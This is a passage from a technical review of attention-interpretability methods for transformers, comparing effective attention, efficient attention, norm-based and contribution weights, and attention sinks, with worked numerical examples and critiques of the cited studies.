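| MRPC | 45.9 | 31.8 → 13.0 | 14.9 → 3.6 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 3.4 → 25.5 | 39.8 → 40.4 |
| QNLI | 38.4 | 27.9 → 5.1 | 15.2 → 3.4 | 7.4 → 15.8 | 4.7 → 29.3 | 45.1 → 46.4 |
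| STS-B | 21.9 | 35.5 → 13.6 | 1.8 → 0.6 | 8.2 → 10.3 | 4.0 → 36.0 | 50.4 → 39.4 |
| SST-2 | 10.4 | 17.6 → 14.6 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 6.1 → 11.5 | 38.5 → 33.8 | 37.8 → 39.4 |

On four of the tasks, the share of vertical maps fell by more than half and the share of block maps rose by 22 to 32 points. Sun and Marasović interpret this as a shift from delimiter tokens to features that matter for the task. They recommend effective attention for studying transformers in general.

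The raw percentages for RTE and QNLI are identical in four of the five classes, which looks like a copying error. SST-2 does not fit the account, because its share of block maps fell. Oddly, 38.5% of its raw maps counted as block, a pattern meant for sentence pairs, even though each SST-2 input is a single sentence.

Kovaleva and colleagues' classifier scored an F1 of 0.86 on the hand-sorted maps of raw attention, which have no negative entries. Sun and Marasović report no accuracy for effective attention. A similar change of input lowered accuracy in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), where a classifier trained on the same labels scored 0.81 on raw maps and 0.74 on maps adjusted for the length of the value vectors.

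Sun and Marasović also compared how much CLS in the last layer attends to SEP, to itself, to punctuation, and to nouns, pronouns and verbs. With raw attention, SEP was among the top two on every task except QNLI. With effective attention, it stayed there only on SST-2, and more of the weight went to words. When a text had several tokens of one kind, they used the largest weight. This favours nouns over separators once the projection has spread the weights out, because the largest of twenty similar weights tends to exceed the larger of two.

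One of Sun and Marasović's examples resembles the "make" and "them" case. In an RTE text about new antibiotics, raw attention was strongest on SEP, while effective attention highlighted every mention of "antibiotics". They consider this a linguistic feature that the raw weights had hidden. But similar value vectors would produce the same pattern, whichever mention the head had drawn information from.

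Finally, they compared attention before and after fine-tuning. Both raw and effective attention changed most in the last two layers. They argue that the two had to agree because only the effective part influences the output. That does not quite follow, because fine-tuning could change the raw weights within the null space. It also changes T, which can alter the effective attention even where the raw weights stay the same.

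### The disagreement over CLS

In Brunner and colleagues' passage, the attention on both CLS and SEP vanished. Sun and Marasović found no such change for CLS, which received about as much effective attention as raw attention, both from itself in the last layer and from other words in all layers. They concluded that effective attention reduces the weight on SEP but not on CLS, and attributed the difference to SEP's role in BERT's pretraining and CLS's role in the fine-tuned task.

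The explanation is doubtful, since BERT's pretraining also used CLS to predict whether one text followed another. But the two studies examined different models. Brunner and colleagues used the pretrained model on Wikipedia, and based their claim about CLS vanishing on one head and one passage. Sun and Marasović used models fine-tuned to classify texts from the final CLS vector, which could lead CLS to carry more information. They also compared the two kinds of attention by eye on colour maps, and had to set the colour range for effective attention from the data. Kobayashi and colleagues, who used the pretrained model and a different measure, found that CLS contributed little, as Brunner and colleagues' example suggests. Running both models on the same texts would show whether fine-tuning accounts for the difference.

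### Padding and short sentences

Most of the texts in these five tasks are too short to produce a null space. Brunner and colleagues counted 58 tokens on average in MRPC's development set, with a range of 26 to 92. That is somewhat more than the figure in *ADePT*, partly because BERT splits some words and adds CLS and SEP. An average STS-B or SST-2 input is still far shorter than 64 tokens, so its effective attention should equal its raw attention unless some value vectors are linearly dependent. Yet the share of block maps rose more on STS-B than on any other task, from 4% to 36%.

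Padding is the likely reason. Models process texts in batches, and software often pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens so that all have the same length. A mask sets the attention weights on padding to zero, but the padding positions still have value vectors. If a 25-token text has 103 padding tokens, V has 128 rows and a rank of at most 64, so the null space has at least 64 dimensions.

Sun and Marasović do not mention padding. They set the maximum length to 128 and left the other settings at the defaults of Hugging Face's library, whose example script for these tasks, *run glue*, pads shorter inputs to the maximum length by default. They also define d_s as the maximum input length when they explain why a null space exists, but its existence depends on the number of rows that the head can use.

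If padding was included, the projection moved weight from words to positions that the head had masked out, which is the same error as including future tokens in a causal model. The amount moved depends on how closely the padding vectors resemble combinations of the word vectors, so the effect may differ between tasks. This would explain how short texts could change so much, and it might also have affected the block patterns, since a padded map has a visible border between text and padding. Deleting the padding rows before the projection would fix the problem. Until someone repeats the comparison that way, the percentages are weak evidence about BERT's attention to its words. Brunner and colleagues' correlations do not have this problem, because padded inputs would not have given a correlation of exactly 1 below 64 tokens.

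Sun and Marasović's evaluation took about twice as long with effective attention, for instance 58 seconds instead of 29 on RTE and 21 minutes instead of 11 on QNLI. The extra time went into decomposing a matrix for each of BERT's 144 heads. They suggest using only part of a dataset if speed matters.

### Few uses in current language models

No published study seems to apply effective attention to a GPT-type language model. Researchers who wanted to improve on raw weights have usually accounted for the length of the value vectors instead. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (2022) did so to predict how long people spend reading each word. The choice of weights made little difference, since most predictors correlated above 0.85 across versions. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) compared raw and length-adjusted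 weights for finding made-up passages in generated text. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weights also account for direction.

The computation required may be one reason, though the shortcut with VᵀV would reduce it. Long inputs are a more serious obstacle. If a head with dimension 128 copies from exactly one of 8,000 visible tokens, that token's effective weight, averaged over the choice of token, is at most 128/8,000, or 0.016. The rest of the row consists of small positive and negative weights that rebuild the same output from the other 7,999 tokens.

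## Efficient attention: keeping each row's sum at one

When the transformed values are 1, 2 and 3, effective attention for the weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) sums to 0.9, not 1. Other rows can have negative effective weights. Naim and Asher regard both as flaws. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only the parts of a row that affect neither the head's output nor the row's sum.

### Whether an explanation needs probabilities

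Brunner and colleagues had set such a variant aside because keeping the sum at one means keeping some weight that has no effect on the output, and they did not see how to interpret the result. They also doubted that an analysis has to use probabilities just because the softmax produces them.

Naim and Asher argue for probabilities mainly because an attention layer mixes information from several tokens, and they consider a mixture with negative amounts difficult or even impossible for people to interpret. They say probabilities make an explanation more plausible, which is separate from whether it is faithful. Their argument about faithfulness requires unique weights, and effective attention is already unique for a given output and T.

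Weights can also sum to one when some are negative. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weights sum to one, but a token's weight is negative if its value vector points against the head's output, so the minus sign has a clear meaning in their method.

### Projecting with a column of ones

Efficient attention uses the null space of T with an added column of ones:

efficient attention = A − projection of A onto LN([T, 1])

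Brunner and colleagues had used this space to prove that alternative weights exist. Subtracting the projection onto it is the same as projecting A onto the span of T's columns and the column of ones. Naim and Asher compute the second projection directly. They use Gaussian elimination to find a set of independent columns with the same span. If these columns form a matrix B, the standard formula for the projection of a row a is

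efficient attention = aB(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ

Subtracting the average transformed value vector t̄ from every row of T gives an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret. Call the result C. For n visible positions and a head output o,

efficient weight of j = 1/n + (t_j − t̄) · c, where c = (CᵀC)⁺(o − t̄)ᵀ

Every position starts with the same weight, 1/n. The second term adjusts these weights just enough to move the output from the average of the value vectors to o. Efficient attention is therefore the row with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that sum to one and produce o.

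For the values 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and C contains −1, 0 and 1, whose squares add up to 2. The weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) give an output of 2.1, which is 0.1 above the average, so c = 0.1/2 = 0.05. The efficient attention is

(1/3 − 0.05, 1/3, 1/3 + 0.05) ≈ (0.283, 0.333, 0.383)

This row sums to one, and the output is still 0.283 + 0.667 + 1.150 = 2.1. Subtracting the effective attention, (0.15, 0.30, 0.45), leaves (0.133, 0.033, −0.067). This remainder, the ineffective weight that Brunner and colleagues did not want to keep, contributes 0.133 + 0.067 − 0.200 = 0 to the output.

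In a causal model, the average and the projection must include only visible positions. The shortcut for effective attention, which updates a small matrix at each new token, still works if it also keeps a running sum of the value vectors.

Like effective attention, efficient attention depends only on the output and the value vectors. A head that puts all its weight on the middle token has an output of 2, and its efficient attention is one third for every token. A head that averages all three tokens has the same efficient attention.

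### Negative weights

Efficient weights can be negative, although Naim and Asher state that they cannot and offer a proof. A counterexample is the row (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which a softmax produces from scores of about 4.6, 0 and 0. With values 1, 2 and 3, the row's output is 1.03, which is 0.97 below the average, so c = −0.485 and the efficient attention is about (0.818, 0.333, −0.152). These weights sum to one and reproduce the output, since 0.818 + 0.667 − 0.455 = 1.03.

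The proof uses induction on the number of tokens. It assumes that the raw weights are positive, that the efficient weights sum to one, that the removed weights sum to zero, and that the efficient and removed weights are orthogonal. The argument is correct for two tokens, where the constraints allow only two cases: the projection removes nothing, or both efficient weights are one half.

To get from n tokens to n + 1, the proof expresses the last efficient weight as one minus the sum of the others, expresses the last removed weight in a similar way, and then applies the result for n tokens to the remaining weights. But those weights no longer satisfy the assumptions, so the result does not apply to them. In the counterexample, the removed part is (0.162, −0.323, 0.162), and all the assumptions hold for the three tokens. Without the first token, the efficient weights are 0.333 and −0.152, which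 sum to 0.182 instead of one. The removed weights sum to −0.162 instead of zero, and the two parts are no longer at right angles.

With the values 1, 2 and 3, an efficient weight is negative whenever the output is below 4/3 or above 8/3. These two intervals make up a third of the possible range. Negative weights should be common in heads that concentrate on one token. Suppose a BERT head puts all its weight on one of 128 positions, and the value vectors span all 64 dimensions. Averaged over the choice of position, the efficient weight at that position is 65/128, or about 0.51. The other 127 weights then sum to about 0.49. Their average is only 0.004, but their typical size is about 0.04, so nearly half of them would be negative if the value vectors were random.

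Efficient weights are also the fitted values from a linear regression of a row's raw weights on the value vectors, with an intercept. Effective weights are the fitted values from the same regression without the intercept. Fitted values can be negative even if all the data are positive, so both kinds of weights can be negative.

One could instead choose the shortest row among those that give the same output, sum to one and have no negative entries, an option Brunner and colleagues also mentioned. For the counterexample, this gives (0.97, 0.03, 0). The result is always a valid set of probabilities and is the same for all valid rows with the same output, so it has the properties that Naim and Asher wanted. However, it has no formula as simple as a projection, so one has to solve a small optimisation problem for every row.

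### A constant added to every value vector

There is a better argument for keeping the sum at one, which Naim and Asher do not make. Because a row of attention weights sums to one, adding the same vector to every value vector adds exactly that vector to the head's output. Subtracting it from the output bias, the constant that the layer adds to its output, then leaves the model's output unchanged for every input.

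Software for studying transformers routinely makes such changes. By default, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* moves each head's value bias into the output bias, because the value bias has a constant effect on the output and can make the head harder to interpret. This step can affect even a model with no value biases, because an earlier step may create them from the constant in the preceding normalisation layer.

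In the three-token example, subtracting 2 from every value and adding 2 to the output bias changes the values to −1, 0 and 1. Subtracting 3 changes them to −2, −1 and 0. The raw weights are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) throughout:

| Values | Head output | Output bias | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.1 | 0 | (0.15, 0.30, 0.45) | (0.283, 0.333, 0.383) |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 2 | (−0.05, 0, 0.05) | (0.283, 0.333, 0.383) |
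| −2, −1, 0 | −0.9 | 3 | (0.36, 0.18, 0) | (0.283, 0.333, 0.383) |

The output and the bias add up to 2.1 in every row, but the third token has the highest effective attention in one version and the first token has the highest in another. Two researchers could analyse the same model with different software and disagree about which token matters most. Efficient attention is the same in all three versions, because adding a constant to every value vector does not change the span of T's columns and the column of ones.

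This weakens Brunner and colleagues' reason for using T alone. Raising all three weights by 0.1 would add 0.6 to the output if the values are 1, 2 and 3, and nothing if they are −1, 0 and 1, so the effect depends on how one writes the model. A softmax can never make this change, because the row would then sum to 1.3. Changes that keep the sum at one have the same effect in every version of the model. The example also casts doubt on Brunner and colleagues' suggestion that the signs of effective weights may be informative, since the first token's effective weight is positive, negative and positive in the three versions.

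Other measures that use the value vectors have the same problem. For example, Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weights are about (0.10, 0.48, 0.43) when the values are 1, 2 and 3, but (−2, 0, 3) when the values are −1, 0 and 1. Anyone who reports such measures should therefore say whether the value vectors include the bias.

The argument does not apply to the gpt-oss models, whose token weights sum to less than one. In these models, adding a constant to every value vector would change the output by an amount that varies with the input, so the output bias could not cancel it.

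### Experiments on four datasets

Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on IMDB, AG News, SST and 20 Newsgroups. They reused Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifiers, which are not transformers, and projected with the matrix of hidden states instead of T. Naim and Asher's code can use either an LSTM or a simpler network that processes each word on its own.

They ran three experiments. In the first, they replaced each text's attention weights with the efficient projection of those weights and compared the predictions. In the second, they trained an adversary with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, which produces different weights but similar predictions, and checked whether its weights had the same projection as the original ones. In the third, they subtracted every weight from one, projected the result and checked whether the prediction changed.

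The table first gives the root-mean-square difference in predictions for the first experiment and for the adversary. The next column gives the distance between the original and adversarial projections, which is the length of their difference divided by the sum of their lengths. This distance is 0 for identical rows and at most 1. The last column gives the change in predictions in the third experiment, measured by the Wasserstein distance (the average distance the numbers in one set must move to match another set).

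| Dataset | Average words | Original vs projected: predictions | Original vs adversary: predictions | Original vs adversary: projections | Weights subtracted from one: predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 179 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| SST | 19 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

The algebra implies that the predictions in the first experiment should be equal apart from rounding. The differences are small, but much larger than ordinary rounding would cause. On AG News the adversary, a separately trained model, came closer to the original predictions than the projection did. Naim and Asher attribute the differences to errors in the calculation. One possible source of error is the choice of which nearly dependent columns to discard.

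Most of the texts were probably too short for the projection to remove anything. Jain and Wallace's LSTM, whose settings Wiegreffe and Pinter reused, has 128 units in each direction, so each hidden state has 256 numbers. The null space is certain to exist only for texts of more than 257 words, and the average text is shorter than that in all four datasets. In a shorter text, the weights are unique unless some hidden states are linearly dependent. With the simpler network, repeated words have identical hidden states, but moving weight between two occurrences of "film" hardly changes how a reader would interpret a heat map.

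This also undermines Naim and Asher's explanation of why uniform weights do so well on some of these tasks, which is that efficient weights are already close to uniform. For a typical AG News text of 36 words, the LSTM's efficient weights should equal its raw weights.

### Equal predictions and equal head outputs

If two rows of weights give the same averaged vector from the same value vectors, they must have the same efficient projection. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary has its own hidden states, so its value vectors can differ from the first model's. Its averaged vector can differ too, because it only has to match the first model's predictions.

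Suppose two words have the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the final layer adds the two numbers in their weighted average. The weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give different averages but the same score, 1. There is no null space to remove, so each row of weights is its own efficient attention. Two rows can therefore have different efficient attention and still give the same prediction, although Naim and Asher say that their mathematics predicts otherwise.

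Naim and Asher nevertheless report that the original and adversarial projections are almost the same, because the average Wasserstein distance between them is only 0.005 to 0.029. The other measure, in the table above, does not support this. On 20 Newsgroups it is 0.70, close to the 0.71 that two rows would score if each put all its weight on a different word. They consider that measure less robust and blame the poor match on the small size of the dataset, on which the adversary also failed to reproduce the predictions. But the same measure is 0.33 on IMDB, where the predictions matched well.

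The Wasserstein distances seem not to depend on which word each weight belongs to. In the third experiment, the distances between the two sets of projected weights were 0.98 on IMDB, 0.94 on AG News, 0.88 on SST and 0.97 on 20 Newsgroups. For a text of n words, comparing the weights with one minus the weights as two unordered lists of numbers gives a distance of about 1 − 2/n, which is 0.99, 0.94, 0.89 and 0.98 at the average text lengths. The same kind of comparison gives a distance of zero between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), although the two words' weights are swapped.

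The same match suggests that Naim and Asher did not rescale the weights after subtracting them from one. The new weights for an IMDB review of average length would then sum to 178, and the final layer would receive a vector far larger than any it received in training. A change in the prediction after this intervention is weak evidence that the prediction depends on how attention is divided among the words.

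## Measures that count the length and direction of value vectors

Effective and efficient attention depend only on a head's output and its value vectors. Other measures start from the raw weights and adjust them for the vectors they multiply.

### Weight times length

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed the norm-based measure, which is the length of a position's weighted vector:

norm-based measure of j = ‖a_ij t_j‖ = a_ij ‖t_j‖

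Here a_ij is the attention weight, and t_j includes the value bias. Removing position j's term from the sum without changing the other weights would move the head's output by exactly this distance.

They applied the measure to BERT-base on the 992 Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had used, which average 122 tokens. On average, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths within a head was 22% of their mean. The figure was only 12% for the vectors entering a layer, so much of the variation comes from the head's own matrices, which stretch some directions more than others.

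For some tokens, the lengths also offset the weights, because the vector tends to be shorter where the weight is larger. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. As a result, SEP contributes little in BERT's middle layers despite its large share of the raw weight, which agrees with its low effective attention. The SEP correlation pools all 144 heads. Within one head and one text, a given SEP has the same value vector for every position that attends to it, so the correlation comes from differences between heads, layers and texts. Heads that put more weight on SEP tend to give it a shorter vector.

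Common words also had shorter vectors. Frequency rank (1 for the most common word) had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Without special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. A map of raw weights therefore tends to overstate what very common words add to the output.

Kobayashi and colleagues also examined word alignment, the original reason for reading attention as an explanation. They trained a German-to-English transformer and matched each English word to the source word with the highest score. The match can be made when the model is about to produce the English word, or one step later, when the model takes that word as input to predict the next one. The table gives the alignment error rate against human alignments, in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

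| English word to match | Layers | Raw weights | Norm-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word being read in | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Word being read in | Average of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Word about to be produced | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Word about to be produced | Average of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |

Two conventional alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. Much of the improvement came from tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker, which received heavy weight but had a short vector. Finding the best layer requires the human alignments, although picking the layer with the largest average norm also gave an error rate of 25.0 for words being read in. The same rule failed for words about to be produced, with an error rate of 83.0. Agreement with human alignments is evidence that the measure is plausible, but little evidence that it is faithful.

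### Adding direction

Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel, which a measure of length alone cannot detect. Cunningham and Cirone therefore projected each weighted vector onto the head's output o_i:

contribution weight of j = (a_ij t_j · o_i) / ‖o_i‖² = a_ij × (‖t_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(t_j, o_i)

A value vector's contribution weight is the product of its attention weight, its length relative to that of the output o_i, and the cosine of the angle between the vector and o_i. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The contribution weights sum to one because the value vectors, multiplied by their attention weights, add up to o_i.

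Suppose a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on the vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 4). Its output is (0.2, 0.4), which has length 0.447.

| Weight | Vector | Weighted vector | Norm-based measure | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 4.47 | 0.447 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | (−2, 0) | (−0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 4.47 | −0.447 | −0.8 |
| 0.1 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 8.94 | 0.894 | 0.8 |

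The contributions of the first two positions nearly cancel, leaving 0.2 of the output. The third position contributes the other 0.8 with only a tenth of the attention, yet both raw weights and the norm-based measure rank it last.

The norm-based measure still gives the effect of removal correctly, since deleting the first position would move the output by 1.0 and deleting the third by only 0.4. A position that matters can even have a contribution weight of zero. If the weighted vectors are (0, 1) and (1, −1), the output is (1, 0), and the first vector is at right angles to it, so its contribution weight is zero. Without that vector, the output would be (1, −1), which is longer than (1, 0) and points 45 degrees away from it.

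Contribution weights also become very large when the vectors almost cancel, because the formula divides by the squared length of the output. Changing the third vector in the table from (0, 4) to (0, 0.4) gives contribution weights of about 4.8, −3.8 and 0.04. Cunningham and Cirone mostly use a second version, which projects onto the summed output of all heads in the layer. In this version, a head with little output has small contribution weights, and the weights sum to one over the whole layer.

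In Llama-3.1-8B, direction affected contribution weights more than length did. For tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights on a set of educational web pages. Multiplying them by relative length raised this to 58%, while multiplying them instead by the cosine between the value vector and the output raised it to 83%. Cunningham and Cirone also found that this cosine averaged only about 0.012, so a long vector is nearly as likely to oppose the output as to reinforce it. These figures don't show whether the measure identifies the tokens a model needs, which they tested separately by removing some tokens.

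### Removing value vectors from language models

The removal tests used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, with texts of up to 512 tokens. Cunningham and Cirone scored each token in each head by its average importance to its own and all later positions. In every layer, they then set the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring value vectors to zero and measured the change in perplexity. A good measure should cause a large rise when the top-scoring vectors go and a small one when the bottom-scoring vectors go. They compared four scores:

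- the attention weight
- the weight times the vector's length
- that product divided by the length of the layer's output
- the absolute value of the contribution weight, so that strongly opposing tokens count as important

On the GSM8K mathematics problems, contribution weights did best for all four models and at every removal rate, and raw weights did worst. Multiplying by length helped, dividing by the output's length added little, and including direction brought the largest gain. The order was mostly the same on the web pages. Cunningham and Cirone also removed the lowest-scoring vectors from Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on benchmarks such as MMLU (exam questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and Winogrande (pronoun puzzles). The model kept its original accuracy up to a higher removal rate when the vectors were scored using contribution weights. They report these results only in plots, so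 the order of the measures is clearer than the size of the gaps.

The test may have been unfair to raw weights. It seems to rank the vectors from all heads in a layer together, but attention weights sum to one in every head, however small the head's output. Some of the gain could come from identifying important heads rather than important tokens. The test also deletes value vectors, which no longer represent single words beyond the first layer.

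### Leaving sinks out of the test

In their main removal test, Cunningham and Cirone did not delete attention sinks, the positions that receive large weight with little relation to their meaning. They identified sinks by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token. Deleting sinks damages the model so severely that it would hide differences in how well the measures rank meaningful tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 0.708 of the attention on average, but its contribution weight was only 0.142. (Their table has identical figures for the 3B model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

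In an appendix, Cunningham and Cirone repeat the test with sinks included. Deleting the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse immediately, while deleting those with the largest contribution weights degraded them gradually. By the test's own criterion, a measure is better if deleting its top tokens does more damage, so this result favors attention weights. Cunningham and Cirone instead treat it as evidence against attention weights, which they think wrongly rank sinks as the most critical tokens.

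The opposite test, deleting the lowest-scoring tokens, supports this reading. Qwen3-8B deteriorated early because it has several sinks and most of the measures gave some of them low scores. Excluding sinks makes sense for someone who wants to know which words supplied content, but the resulting ranking does not cover everything the model relies on.

### Sinks as storage for unused weight

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how researchers discovered attention sinks while trying to generate long texts more efficiently. A model that stores only the most recent keys and values works well until it discards those of the first few tokens. Its perplexity then rises by orders of magnitude, but keeping four initial tokens brings it back down to its earlier level.

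The usual explanation starts from the softmax. A head's weights must sum to one even if no token is relevant, so the head needs somewhere to put weight without changing its output much. A position with a short value vector serves this purpose. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, wrote the effect as a gate. If the sink has weight a_s and a value vector of zero, then

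head output = (1 − a_s) × (average of the other value vectors, with their weights rescaled to sum to one)

A sink weight of 0.98 therefore reduces the output to a fiftieth of that average. Deleting the sink's column from a heat map and rescaling the rest can be misleading, because two heads with sink weights of 0.98 and 0.2 could then look identical, although the second has an output 40 times as long.

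The equation also explains why removing the first tokens from the key-value cache does so much harm. Without the sink's key, the softmax redistributes the sink's attention weight of 0.98 among the other tokens, so a head whose output was close to zero now produces a full-sized one.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks force a model to form a sink. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. A one-layer softmax model with an error close to zero must put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. If it put weight on ordinary tokens instead, their value vectors would have to be nearly zero to keep the output at zero, and the model could then not output their average at the trigger. With more layers, the proof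 guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one position. A variant of attention whose weights need not sum to one solves the task without a sink.

Sinks also fade in trained models whose heads have another way to add almost nothing to the output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes work that added one to the softmax's denominator so that the weights could sum to less than one. This reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) compared several such mechanisms in models of 10 to 350 million parameters, including the learned extra term that the gpt-oss models use. A mechanism controlled by the query removed the sink, but a gate that shrank each value vector according to its own content did not. This fits the storage account, because whether a head has anything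 useful to read depends on the query.

### Sinks as active suppression

Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks do more than absorb weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, later tokens' value vectors had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another, but an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of the first token. They suggest that the sink cancels a drift in the later tokens' shared direction, which many small weights on ordinary tokens would otherwise produce. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) also reports that the sink's value vector has a distinctive direction and is not just close to zero.

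They tested the idea by gradually shrinking the first token's value vectors to zero in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily, which they took as evidence against a passive role. They also found that a head's output was shortest when the sink had somewhat less than all the weight, because the other tokens' vectors then partly cancel the sink's. When the sink has all the weight, the output is its own vector.

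The cosines limit how much this opposition can shorten an output. Adding one vector to another can at best reduce the second to √(1 − cos²) of its length, which is 0.98 for a cosine of −0.2. If the remaining attention is spread evenly over many tokens with equally long vectors, the average cosines above give the sink's vector a cosine of about −0.45 with the average of those vectors, which lowers the limit to 0.89. Opposition of this size could change an output's direction considerably, but most of the reduction in length must come from the low weight on the other tokens.

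In a similar experiment, Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero after the model had stored its keys and values. They did this first in all heads, and then only in heads where the first token received more than 0.75 of the attention on average. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks.

| Model | Unchanged | Zero in all heads | Zero in strong-sink heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
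| Qwen3-8B | 70.36 | 64.10 | 70.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.91 | 65.90 | 67.09 |

They call the loss from zeroing all heads negligible, but Qwen3-8B lost six points on average and 25 on MMLU. The last column is better evidence for their view. In heads that use the first token heavily as a sink, the token's value vector hardly affects these benchmarks, and the loss comes from heads that give the token less weight. Cunningham and Cirone did not separate the two kinds of head, so the rise in perplexity they found may also come from the heads that give the first token less weight.

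In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) interpret the sink's value vector as a shared bias, a nearly constant vector that the head adds at every position. They removed single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model for text, sound and video. Removing a head with an average sink weight of 0.755 raised the score on a test of audio-visual errors by 1.36 points, while removing one with an average of 0.776 lowered it by 3.91 points. A large sink weight does not make a head dispensable. These results are weaker evidence about the sink's vector, because removing a head also removes whatever it does at the few positions where it attends to something else.

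Treating the sink's value vector as a shared bias brings the two accounts closer together. In a causal model that starts every text with the same token, the first position can attend only to itself, so its value vector in a given head is the same for every text. As with efficient attention, one can subtract this vector from all the head's value vectors and add it to the output bias without changing the model's output. The sink's value vector is then exactly zero, so it doesn't oppose any other vector. Its length and direction therefore depend partly on how one writes the model.

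Setting the original vector to zero removes a constant that later layers adapted to during training, which alone could raise perplexity. A better test of active suppression would zero the sink's vector, add back its average contribution, and check whether perplexity still rises.

Some sinks in image models clearly carry content. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) identifies two groups of sinks in the vision transformer DINOv2. Sinks in the first group, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, and replacing these with zero had little effect on the final image representations. Sinks in the second group, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and sent much the same vector to every position. Removing their contribution changed the representations. Both groups produce the same bright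 stripe in a heat map, and only the value vectors distinguish them. Language models need to be tested separately for sinks of the second kind, because the first token in a causal model cannot collect information from the rest of the text.

### The same output with different scores

Correcting for value vectors does not make the scores unique. In the earlier example with values 1, 2 and 3, two rows of weights with the same output have these scores:

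| Raw weights | Norm-based measure | Contribution weights | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.2, 1.0, 0.9) | (0.10, 0.48, 0.43) | (0.15, 0.30, 0.45) |
| (0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0, 1.8, 0.3) | (0, 0.86, 0.14) | (0.15, 0.30, 0.45) |

In the first row, the second and third tokens contribute almost equally. In the second, the middle token contributes six times as much as the third. The algebra is similar for longer vectors. Adding a change n from the left null space to a row of weights changes the contribution weight of position j by

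n_j (t_j · o) / ‖o‖²

These changes sum to zero because the vectors n_j t_j sum to zero, so the contribution weights still sum to one but are distributed differently across positions. The norm-based measure becomes |a_j + n_j| ‖t_j‖, which usually differs from its original value wherever n_j is not zero.

Both measures eliminate one kind of ineffective weight, because a position whose value vector is zero scores zero whatever its attention weight. SEP in BERT and many first tokens in language models have value vectors that are nearly zero, which is why these measures and effective attention can give similar results for sinks. Their results differ when ineffective changes shift weight among value vectors of ordinary length.

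Kobayashi and colleagues see it as an advantage that their measure differs from raw attention for texts of any length, whereas effective attention equals raw attention for short texts. But the two measures have different purposes. A short text can have unique attention weights and still have value vectors of very different lengths.

| Measure | Question it answers about one head | Same for every row with the same output? |
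|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | What share of the average did this position receive? | No |
| Norm-based measure | How far would the output move without this position's term? | No |
| Contribution weight | What share of the output, along its own direction, came from this position? | No |
| Effective attention | What is the shortest row of numbers that gives this output? | Yes |
| Efficient attention | What is the shortest such row that sums to one? | Yes |

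A "no" in the last column is not a defect for someone who wants to know what a head did with a particular text. If the head had used (0, 0.9, 0.1) instead of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the middle token would have supplied more of the output. All five measures stop at the head's output. Connecting a position there to a word in the input requires tracing the vectors back through the earlier layers.

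## How tokens mix across layers, and how attention is traced back to the input

From a transformer's second layer onward, attention heads average vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Suppose that in "the river bank", the first layer copies information about "river" to the position of "bank". A second-layer head with a weight of 0.9 on that position draws on both words, but a heat map would show that weight only on "bank". Brunner and colleagues noted that many published analyses do not account for this mixing. Some draw attention as lines between words in late layers, and others add up the attention one position receives across several layers.

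### Tokens that mix but stay recognisable

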